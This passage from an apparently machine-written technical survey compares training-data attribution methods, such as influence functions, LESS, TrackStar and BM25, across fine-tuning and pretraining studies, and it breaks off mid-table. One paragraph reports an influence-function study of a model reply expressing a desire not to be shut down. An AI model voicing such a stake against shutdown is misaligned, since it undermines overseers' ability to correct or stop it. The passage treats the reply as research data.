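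Two examples from the same benchmark may also have little in common. Most TriviaQA questions share a genre but no rule, and two GSM8K problems can need different operations. Even when both datasets contain the same questions, at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs consist of one question in two formats. Averaging over all pairs would hide a strong link between a few of them, whereas attribution ranks individual examples. The seven formats also exclude written reasoning. The answer to a GSM8K problem becomes "B", "True" or a number in JSON, but a shared way of reasoning would show most clearly in worked solutions. Kim and colleagues note that they used only English question-answering benchmarks, that JSON was their only structured format, and that they chose how to group the formats.

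### The answer formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the 13,533 examples that LESS selected for each of its three targets. They sorted these examples by answer format with a rule-based classifier and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The classifier agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples.

| Target | Format of its answers | Over-selection of that format |
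|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Letter | 3.7 times |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA, reading comprehension in nine languages | Short answer | 1.9 times |

The middle figure, 2.4, depends on the classifier, which recognised step-by-step reasoning in only 6% of the examples from a source made up entirely of it. Counting that whole source as step-by-step reasoning lowers the figure to 1.7, which is still the largest for that target.

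Letter answers are 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but they still make up only about 3% of the selection (some 450 examples), compared with 0.9% of the pool (roughly 2,400). If the score had depended on format alone, LESS would have selected nearly all 2,400 first, but it left out more than four-fifths of them. Length changed more, with long free-text answers falling from 68% of the pool to around 14% of the selection. The selections therefore support the claim that LESS strongly favors certain kinds of answer, but not the claim that it responds only to format.

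Kim and colleagues dispute Xia and colleagues' interpretation but not the measured gains. If a test requires a letter as the answer, training on examples with letter answers can raise the score, whatever else those examples teach. But the gains have not always reappeared. In *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used LESS to choose fine-tuning data for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from a different pool. On MMLU the fine-tuned model scored 60.0%, against an average of 60.2% for three random selections. On GSM8K the scores were 59.5% and 59.6%, and on BBH 64.2% and 65.6%. Better results after training on LESS's selections were the main reason to think that its attribution scores reflected something about the task, and this experiment showed no improvement over random selection.

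### Where the methods agree

If several methods with different inputs ranked the same examples highly, their agreement might point to a shared cause. Schoenegger and Roth tested for such agreement on 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 random training documents for each. Their datasets covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing.

Their most informative test measures how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods from the same family. It was no higher than 65% between gradient scores and either word overlap or embeddings.

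Plain gradient products and influence functions, which add the inverse Hessian, predicted each other well, but their rankings had a negligible correlation. The predictor has a single weight, fitted separately for each query, and this weight can be negative. It therefore reaches 75% accuracy whether two methods order 75% of the pairs alike or only 25%. High accuracy alone does not show that the methods agree on pairs of documents, as Schoenegger and Roth suggest they do. Without a positive correlation, it means that the two rankings ran in opposite directions in at least some cases, so including the inverse Hessian can change which examples rank highest.

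To see what caused the agreements, the researchers read 60 sets of nearest neighbours. For one maths query, the solution broke the problem into parts, as did the solutions of its nearest neighbours by gradient, but not those of its neighbours by RepSim (the similarity of the model's own last-layer states). For one coding query, the neighbours under both gradients and BM25 had answers that were just a block of code, but only one of them was useful for solving the problem. For another coding query, the gradient neighbours seemed unrelated in content, while all but one of the embedding neighbours were relevant. These few cases, read by hand, are consistent with gradient scores depending heavily on the form of the answer.

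Schoenegger and Roth consider word overlap a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning. Developers often generate such data from templates, such as a request that a model write a maths problem for an imagined persona, so BM25 often matches the template's wording. Instruction tuning is also meant to teach behaviour, and two examples can teach the same behaviour in different words. The argument is plausible, but the study compared the methods only with each other and never retrained a model without the top-ranked documents, so it does not show which method is closer to the real effect of training. The researchers looked for shared formats, keywords and topics, so their readings cannot show how often the neighbours shared a rule.

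Anders and colleagues' results give a reason to take word overlap seriously. Their influence scores agreed more with BM25 when they included the Hessian. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, and 28% of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. For unrelated rankings of 100,000 documents, both figures would be 1%. When the cutoff was widened from the top 1,000 to the top 20,000, the shares were about 80% and 65%. Documents that share many words with an answer thus tend to have high influence scores, but many high-scoring documents share few words with the answer.

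Researchers often save computation by using BM25 to find candidates and computing influence only for those. Anders and colleagues tested how well each method could tell the other's top 100 documents from random ones. Influence scores identified BM25's top 100 with an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while BM25 identified the top 100 by influence with 0.63. A BM25 filter would therefore discard many influential documents, starting with those whose wording differs most from the query. In fine-tuning data, these would include the examples that could best demonstrate a shared mechanism.

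The study is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than about web text, because its documents came from a pretraining collection. Agreement with BM25 ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. The study ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so a document that made the answer less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely.

### Tracing facts to known sources

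Fact tracing can show, up to a point, which attribution methods are right, which agreement between methods cannot, because it uses training documents labelled with the facts they state. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), by Akyürek and colleagues, introduced this test for language models, with a dataset called FTRACE. The test scores methods by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if a correct document always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct one always comes second. BM25 reached 0.78 without any tuning, while the best attribution method reached 0.68 after extensive tuning.

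TracIn surprisingly did better with gradients from the pretrained model than with those from the fine-tuned one. A likely explanation is the factor $1-p$ in the usual loss, which shrinks the gradients of facts that the fine-tuned model has just learned.

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE is unfair to attribution methods because the documents that state a fact usually share words with the question about it. Their remedy was to swap answers, although they describe it as paraphrasing. They chose 20 entities and replaced each with a wrong one in half of the training examples that had it as the answer. For example, the model might learn that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. If the fine-tuned model then places Pietro Ferrero's death in Canada instead of Italy, the task is to find the training examples with the same swap.

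The results below are for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the two tests. Recall is the share of the correct examples that appear in the top 50.

| Method | FTRACE, recall | FTRACE, MRR | Swapped answers, recall | Swapped answers, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| RepSim | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

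By recall, the order reverses, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution does better once word overlap is gone. But BM25's MRR rose from 0.68 to 0.77, so it still usually placed a correct example first or second. Its recall fell partly because the number of correct examples rose from 10 for each fact in FTRACE to an average of about 60 for each swap in the swapped dataset, which is more than the 50 places can hold. The gradient methods improved a great deal by either measure, but they did not do best in every model. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the plain gradient product had a recall of 0.23, below BM25's 0.31, and RepSim equalled the gradient cosine at 0.63.

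It is also unclear what the winning methods matched. The question about Ferrero and the example about the cheese have the same wrong answer, "Canada", and a gradient score computed for that answer will tend to favour examples that teach the model to produce it. The test makes shared words in the question less useful but keeps the shared answer, so a method could do well by matching the answer without detecting a shared mechanism.

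On FTRACE with the eight-billion-parameter model, LESS found only 4% of the labelled documents, while BM25 found 87%. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 10 documents and retrained the model, it answered 29% of the questions correctly without LESS's choices and 39% without BM25's. LESS's choices evidently mattered more, although few of them stated the facts being tested. They may have taught related facts or how to answer this type of question. Removing the top-ranked examples for each swapped entity had an even larger effect in the same model, which still gave the wrong answer in 27% of cases after removal by BM25 and in 1% after removal by gradient cosine. The comparison ranks the methods, but without a run that removed random examples, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from retraining itself.

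### Repetition, distractors and two corrections

Attribution in the invented-function test also gets worse when more documents explain each function, even without distractors. When Yu and colleagues raised the number from 1 to 50, the share of responsible documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. On the rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient method scored above 0.32. So when a top-ranked list contains few examples with the right mechanism, the method may have missed examples that the model did learn from.

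Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to individual tokens. The few tokens that state a fact have small gradients once the model has learned it, and the standard score averages them with all the rest. The first correction computes gradients from the negative log-odds instead of the usual loss:

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Its gradient has the same direction but lacks the factor $1-p$. The second correction averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

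Neither keeping only the top ten tokens nor changing the loss is enough alone. In one run with distractors, doing both raised the share of responsible documents found from 1% to 100%, while the first change alone reached 30% and the second alone reached 35%. Across six methods and all versions of the test, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

The queue rules are closer to the usual sense of a mechanism, since the answer depends on a condition, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. For these rules, the log-odds loss moved one responsible document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. It put most weight on the outcome, meaning the words that match the query's answer, whereas the usual loss had put most weight on the names of objects. This helps to find the right document, but another document can give the same outcome for a different reason, and the two would be hard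 to tell apart with a score based on the outcome words. The queue rules also remained harder than the functions and needed more tokens per document, perhaps because a rule takes more words to state than a value does.

On FTRACE, Yu and colleagues tested the corrections by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the original loss. With both corrections, the drop rose from 7% to 23% for plain gradient products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made a difference of at most six points here, so changing the loss seems to be the more general improvement. All these tests involve single-token answers. Nobody can choose the best number of tokens in advance for an ordinary dataset, because the right documents are unknown.

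A safety test in DATE-LM used a different kind of distractor. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method found them. In a second version, they added between 66 and 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe ones in subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour. With the refusals added, LESS's score, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect), fell from 0.70 to 0.52 for Pythia and from 0.63 to 0.37 for Llama 3.1. The score of WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Training on a refusal ought to make an unsafe answer less likely, so an accurate estimate of influence should have ranked the refusals near the bottom.

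### Influence across languages

Translating an example keeps its meaning but replaces most of its words. In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) used this to study fine-tuning. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, separately on three tasks, with 2,000 examples in each of five languages per task. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a product review is positive. Every answer was one of two labels, so the answer format was constant. For each of 125 test examples per task, they ranked all 10,000 training examples using TracIn with cosine similarity.

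In some results, the training examples seem to share a mechanism with the test case. One Spanish test pair listed a man's professional societies in two different orders, which leaves the meaning unchanged. The three most helpful training examples, in German, English and French, also reordered a list without changing its meaning. One listed the languages a woman speaks, and the other two were translations of each other about a festival's sponsors. Some of the most harmful examples reordered names in a way that changed who was whose parent.

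Each test language drew many of its top 100 examples from other languages. When the researchers doubled the amount of data in one language, more than half of the top examples still came from the others, except for Korean. But if language made no difference, other languages would supply 80% of the top examples when all five were equally represented, and 67% when one was doubled. The test language was usually the largest contributor, so shared language, and with it shared vocabulary, still raised an example's rank.

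Some word overlap also remained, because names often stay the same in translation. For a Spanish pair about tributaries of Romanian rivers, the top two examples were Spanish sentences with the same template but different rivers, and the third was a French example about Romanian rivers. Only about 11% of the influential Korean examples for other languages were entirely in Korean script.

The clearest sign that content matters comes from the sentence-inference task, where about 60% of the influential examples from other languages were translations of examples that also ranked highly in the test language. In the paraphrase task, the share was mostly around 45%. Removing the top 100 examples and retraining lowered the model's confidence in the correct answers for both tasks, so the rankings had identified at least some real causes.

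Choenni and colleagues then trained a paraphrase model without any Korean. If the content of the influential Korean examples had been essential, their translations should have replaced them, but these made up only 5% of the new model's top examples. For Spanish, the share was 14%. Accuracy was still 74% on the Korean test pairs and 81% on the Spanish ones. Many different examples can apparently teach this task, and which of them rank highly depends on what else is in the training set. The researchers also chose only test examples that the model answered correctly, and they did not check whether fine-tuning had changed those answers.

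### From a high score to a shared mechanism

A high gradient score predicts that a small training step on one example would make the answer to another more likely. This can be true even if the examples share only the kind of answer they require. The question about Peru's capital may be a real cause of the correct answer to the warfarin question, because it trains the model to reply with a letter. Its score alone would not distinguish it from the phenytoin question, which involves the same rule as the warfarin question.

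A better comparison would give the bath question the options (A) and (B), then compare its score with those of other two-option questions that have the same correct letter and share equally little vocabulary with the query. If the bath question and others like it consistently rank higher, the format, answer and wording can't explain the difference, and a shared mechanism becomes a serious candidate. None of the studies above made this comparison for individual examples.

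If the bath question does not rank higher, the conclusion is less certain. The model may treat drugs and baths as unrelated, or the example may have taught it something that the score did not reflect, because the relevant tokens were few and the model already predicted them well.

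## What influence functions find in pretraining data

Gradient scores for fine-tuning examples depend heavily on answer format. The best evidence that influence can depend on more than wording and format comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict raw text such as web pages, encyclopedia articles and code. Several groups have computed which of these documents most support a given output, and some of the top-ranked ones share a theme or a method with the output but hardly any of its words.

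### Shared phrases and shared themes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of four sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the most influential training texts for the smallest model shared strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they dealt with survival instinct and with AI systems that have humanlike emotions. For a maths word problem, the most influential text for the smallest model shared only the word "clip" with the problem, while the one for the largest model explained the reasoning for a similar problem.

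The researchers also took the ten English texts with the most influence on the shutdown reply and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of that reply. This influence was considerably stronger in larger models. Shared vocabulary can't explain the trend, because BM25 would have given the translated pairs scores close to zero.

The test still concerns ten texts and one reply, and they share a theme. A story about survival instinct and a plea not to be shut down have the same subject, but neither contains a procedure for solving anything. The maths example comes closer to a shared mechanism, but it is a single case.

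Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when a text contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. By this result, the text "Lima is the capital of Peru" would have almost no influence on the query "The capital of Peru is Lima", even though it states the same fact in the same words. BM25 ignores word order, so it would score this text like any other with those words. Influence therefore differs from word overlap, but in this case the difference makes it less sensitive to meaning. A likely reason is that the model learns to predict what comes next, so a text with Lima first trains it to continue from Lima to Peru but does little to train it to continue from Peru to Lima.

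Averaged over queries, influence was spread about evenly across the network's layers. For some queries it was concentrated in particular layers, with influence related to detailed wording in the bottom and top layers and to more abstract themes in the middle ones. A score computed from the top layers alone would probably give more weight to wording than to themes.

### Documents that show a procedure

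Two texts are more likely to share a theme than a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for shared methods by asking models simple maths questions. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents from the data on which both had trained. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank all the documents by influence for 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The reasoning questions asked both models for the slope of a line through two points. They also asked the smaller model for two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7 and the larger one for solutions to linear equations.

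The 20 slope questions need the same procedure with different numbers. A document that helps with one by demonstrating the procedure should help with the others too. The researchers therefore correlated the 5 million document scores between every pair of questions. Questions from the same reasoning task mostly had positively correlated scores, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions had no such correlation, and neither did questions from different reasoning tasks.

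The slope questions also share nearly all their words, which could explain the correlation. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that look similar but need no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The correlation mostly disappeared. This rules out the wording of the question as the main cause, but the wording of the answer could still matter. The query was the model's full solution, and solutions to slope questions repeat the same steps in similar phrases. Answers to the control questions don't contain those steps. After reading the examples, the researchers attributed some of the correlation to the formatting of the steps and most of it to the procedure. A stronger control would keep the calculation but change the words, such as by asking for a car's average speed from two readings of time and distance.

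The content of the top documents is more convincing. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. The models answered in numbered prose steps, a format neither document shares, so a match in answer format can't account for their rank. For the two-step sums, a practice sheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 questions.

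Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found complete answers to only two for the smaller model and none for the larger. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained a needed step but ranked below the top 500. For example, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the question (5 + 4) × 2.

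Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each influence score by the answer's information content (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it). By this measure, total influence was usually lower for reasoning questions and varied less from question to question. They concluded that the models assemble a procedure from many documents instead of retrieving a stored solution.

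The 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite conclusion is possible, because the models may rely on rare documents that contain the solutions but were missing from the sample. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports them. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from instruction-tuned versions of the models. This omission matters more here, because if fine-tuning taught the models to set out their solutions in numbered steps, the study could not have found the examples responsible.

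### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The low rank of the document with 5 + 4 = 9 illustrates the difference between stating a fact and causing an answer. A document states a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it, and it causes an answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without training on it. A reader can judge whether a document states a fact from the text alone, but its causal effect also depends on the model and the rest of the training data. A document may state a fact and have almost no effect because hundreds of others state it too. It may also make an answer more likely without stating anything that implies it.

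Chang and colleagues measured both properties for 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". To see whether a method finds statements of the fact, they had another language model judge whether each retrieved passage implied it. To measure the effect on the answer, they took the finished eight-billion-parameter model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer:

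$$\Delta(z)=p(y\mid x,\theta')-p(y\mid x,\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the finished model and $\theta'$ the same model after a step on passage $z$. They averaged this change over each method's top ten passages. The table shows results for all 365 million passages of the pretraining text. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall measure how well a method finds passages that state the fact. Recall here is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages.

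| Method | Change in the answer's probability | Recall in the top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 51.5% | 0.338 |
| Gradient cosine | +1.95% | 39.3% | 0.252 |
| BM25 | +0.83% | 84.5% | 0.687 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.04% | 1.5% | 0.003 |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. BM25's mistakes don't explain the difference. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

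The extra training step favours gradient methods, because the product of two gradients estimates the effect of such a step. It also measures which passages would strengthen the answer now, and these may differ from the passages the model learned it from. If a model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, training on another sentence that states this changes little, even if similar sentences were the original cause. So the result shows that influence scores predict the effect of further training better than BM25 does, but it doesn't identify the passages that originally produced the answer.

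Many of the influential passages that did not state the fact were partly related to it. Overall, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer. For a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about someone else named Alemayehu. The name is common in Ethiopia, so the passage may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. For a prompt about a person's native language, the top passage said that the person was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed.

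Inferring a person's language from their birthplace resembles a shared mechanism, because the relation holds for many people. Repeating an answer can help with any question that has the same answer. Both can raise an influence score, so a high score for a passage that doesn't state the fact could reflect either reasoning or a learned tendency to give that answer. As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact, but even in the largest model there was a wide gap between the most influential passages and those that stated the fact.

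### Removing a property and testing recovery

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given property. They then measured how often influence scores recover those sentences. For each question that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly, they ranked 5 million sentences drawn from the training data and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

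Each of the four grammatical properties came with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table's last column gives precision for K-FAC, the most consistent of the three influence methods compared.

| Property | Grammatical and ungrammatical version | Accuracy with and without the filtered sentences | Top-ten sentences with the property |
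|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75% and 50% | 30% |
| Negative polarity items, such as "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% and 54% | 51% |
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% and 91% | 86% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% and 45% | 50% |

The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the grammatical version minus its influence on the ungrammatical one:

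$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

Subtracting the wrong version removes whatever supports both versions equally, such as sentences about boys who get hurt. For reflexives and polarity items, ranking by the correct sentence alone recovered far fewer of the filtered sentences. Outside such tests, there is often no obvious wrong version to subtract.

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives because the subtraction leaves only the pronoun, and the researchers used that same word to identify reflexive sentences. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order after "which". It did worse on the other two properties, so the influence scores for those must reflect more than word overlap.

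The sentences that K-FAC did recover still tended to contain the same key word as the query. For the largest model, 96% of the recovered reflexive sentences had the query's pronoun, 89% of the sentences with "there" had the same quantifier, and 79% of the polarity-item sentences had the same item. If the model had learned one rule for all reflexive pronouns, sentences with "themselves" should influence "himself" queries more often than this. But the model may have learned the rule separately for each word, in which case the scores are right and the mechanism itself is tied to wording.

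Most of the remaining top-ten sentences contained part of the property, such as a negation with no polarity item, but this doesn't show how selective the ranking was without a base rate for such partial matches.

The figures for reflexives and polarity items also depend on how a model's preference is scored. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each sentence by its total probability, which favours shorter sentences. When they used the average per token instead, precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for polarity items, for which only eight queries remained.

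Facts were harder to recover. The researchers used simple relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer for three different phrasings. They removed all sentences that mention both entities, and for rarer entities also those that mention only one. Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC selected for a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. This is partly because sentences that name only one entity are much more common. Scaling every gradient to length one also contributed, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In later tests, sentences that name only one entity are treated as a possible sign of a generic prior.

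The retraining results support the distinction between sentences that state a fact and sentences that cause a model to predict it. Of the facts with enough support in the data, the full Wikipedia model had learned 659. The second model, trained without the sentences that mention both entities, still got 398 of these right. Those sentences were evidently not necessary for many of its answers, unless the filter missed sentences that use other names for the entities. The second model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. The researchers attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers, but the two runs also saw their data in different orders, and there was only one pair of runs. Chance, rather than the missing sentences, may therefore explain why only the full model knew some of the other 261 facts, and no attribution method could find the cause in those cases.

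### Indirect evidence for grammar

A sentence with only part of a property might be noise or a real cause, and retraining without it can show which. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they picked the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't display it directly, then trained a new model without them, using the same initial parameters and data order.

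The query was a margin, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Because raw accuracy jumps between right and wrong and has no useful gradient, Dai and colleagues converted the margin $m$ into a smooth loss:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If the model strongly prefers the correct sentence, the loss is close to zero and the pair contributes little to the gradient. Pairs that the model gets wrong, or barely gets right, contribute most. The researchers computed influence from one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another.

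For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

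These indirect sentences resembled the phenomenon more in structure than in wording. Their word overlap with the queries was only 15% to 33% higher than the random group's, but they met the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate, across the 11 phenomena where the measure could vary. In one test pair, "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" ends correctly in "themselves" or incorrectly in "itself". An influential sentence for this phenomenon, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", lacks the relative clause ("who can sell some couch") but has a subject that the pronoun must agree with.

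The comparison with random sentences provides the base rate that Sindlinger and colleagues' partial cues lacked. It also shows that influence in a very small model can reflect more than general word overlap, although Grosse and colleagues found mostly shared phrases in a model 12 times as large. Grammar may be an easier case because nearly every sentence provides some training in it.

However, the evidence against shared wording is weaker than it looks. Dai and colleagues calculated word overlap with the whole vocabulary of a phenomenon's test pairs, which includes many incidental nouns and verbs. In the ESPN example, both sentences contain "themselves", the one word that matters, but sharing it would barely raise the average overlap. Some of the supposedly indirect sentences also display the phenomenon. For example, "those products" follows the rule that "those" takes a plural noun, but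 the filter missed it because "products" was not on its word list. The largest drops generally occurred for phenomena the models had hardly learned, where removing data may only have shifted a fragile preference.

Direct examples were concentrated at the top of the rankings. For "there" with a quantifier, they made up 90% of the top 100 sentences, 15% of the top 60,000, and about 1% of the corpus. A reader who inspected only the top ten would conclude that the model learned this rule from direct examples. The retraining shows that sentences much further down also matter, at least when tens of thousands of them are taken together.

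### Differences between pretraining and fine-tuning

Together, these studies make it plausible that influence can depend on a shared procedure or grammatical structure, but they do not show that it usually does in fine-tuning, where the examples, the amount of data and the model's starting point are different.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token of a document. If the document derives a formula, the steps of the derivation contribute directly to the gradient. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answer. When the answer is the letter B, the reasoning behind it affects the gradient only through the model's internal states. The findings on procedures are therefore more likely to carry over to fine-tuning on worked solutions, where the model also learns to predict the steps, than to fine-tuning on answers alone.

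The amount of data limits which matches an influence method can find. Ruis and colleagues read the top documents for slope questions and found 20 that showed how to calculate a slope in code or equations. That is 4 per million documents in the sample, though they probably missed some. At the same rate, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would contain 0.04 of them on average. Real fine-tuning sets may include thousands of examples of one procedure, but those examples often share a template, which makes it hard to separate the effect of shared mechanism from that of shared wording.

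Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract matches in a model with 52 billion parameters, four times the size of the largest model in the experiment that crossed task with answer format. A model of that size might depend less on answer format after fine-tuning.

The most important difference may be that a model trained from scratch has to learn procedures from its documents, while a fine-tuned model begins with whatever pretraining taught it. Ruis and colleagues say they left out the fine-tuning data because earlier work suggests that instruction tuning mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. If that is right, a model may learn little from fine-tuning examples about how to calculate a slope and much about how to present the result. The examples' high scores for shared format would then accurately reflect what fine-tuning did, and the documents that taught the procedure would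 be in the pretraining data, which is not being ranked.

Researchers also disagree about whether influence functions work at all on fine-tuned language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that these methods performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their more basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

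Ruis and colleagues got better results when they tested their method on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves counting and subtraction, then repeated the training without the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores. Accuracy averaged 38% over five runs, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples and 43% after removing those with the highest gradient similarity. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples. Accuracy was 74% when they chose the examples by influence score, 81% when they chose them at random and 79% when they chose them by gradient similarity. The examples with high influence scores therefore mattered for these tests. The experiment measured only accuracy, so the model could have learned reasoning from these examples, their answer format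 or both.

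## Attributing the change instead of the final answer

An attribution method will rank the fine-tuning examples for any answer, including one that fine-tuning did not change. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers two questions correctly, each with a probability of 90%. The base model already gave the first answer with a probability of 90% but the second with only 2%, so only the second needs an explanation in terms of fine-tuning. The usual query, the fine-tuned model's loss on the answer, is 0.105 in both cases. The influence function takes its gradients at the fine-tuned model's parameters and has no term for the base model, so it can't identify which answer fine-tuning changed.

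Retraining without an example would partly solve the problem. The runs with and without the example start from the same base model, so the example's effect on the final answer is also its effect on the change. If every example's effect were close to zero, there would be little to explain, but a ranking would not show this because some example always comes first.

The loss also lumps together different kinds of change. In the earlier example, the base model began its reply to the warfarin question with "The" 80% of the time and with A or B 10% of the time each. Suppose fine-tuning teaches it only to reply with a letter, so that A and B now get 50% each. The loss on the correct answer, A, falls from 2.30 to 0.69, although the model has learned nothing about warfarin. The margin avoids this:

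$$m(\theta)=\log p(\text{A}\mid\theta)-\log p(\text{B}\mid\theta)$$

It is zero both before and after fine-tuning. A positive margin means the model scores A higher than B, and a positive flip between these two answers moves the margin from below zero to above zero.

### The margin's change as a sum over training steps

Fine-tuning takes the parameters from $\theta_0$, the base model, through a series of steps to $\theta_T$, the fine-tuned model. The total change in the margin is the sum of its changes at each step:

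$$m(\theta_T)-m(\theta_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[m(\theta_{t+1})-m(\theta_t)\big]$$

If a step is small, the margin changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the parameters. In plain gradient descent on one example $z_t$, that movement is $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$m(\theta_T)-m(\theta_0)\approx-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\nabla m(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

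Each term belongs to the example used in that step. An example's contribution is the sum of its terms, and a positive contribution means training on it pushed the model towards A. This is TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues' method, with the margin in place of the query's loss. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) derives a similar result for a model's output under infinitely small steps. In that result, the prediction is the initial model's output, which reflects what the base model had already learned, plus a weighted sum over training examples.

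A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows the arithmetic. Its margin on the warfarin question is $2a+b-1$, so the margin's gradient is always (2, 1). Both parameters start at zero, so the base model has a margin of −1 and prefers the wrong answer. Training takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Training example | Gradient of its loss | Contribution to the margin | Margin after the step |
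|---|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin question, answer A | (−1.0, −0.4) | +1.2 | 0.2 |
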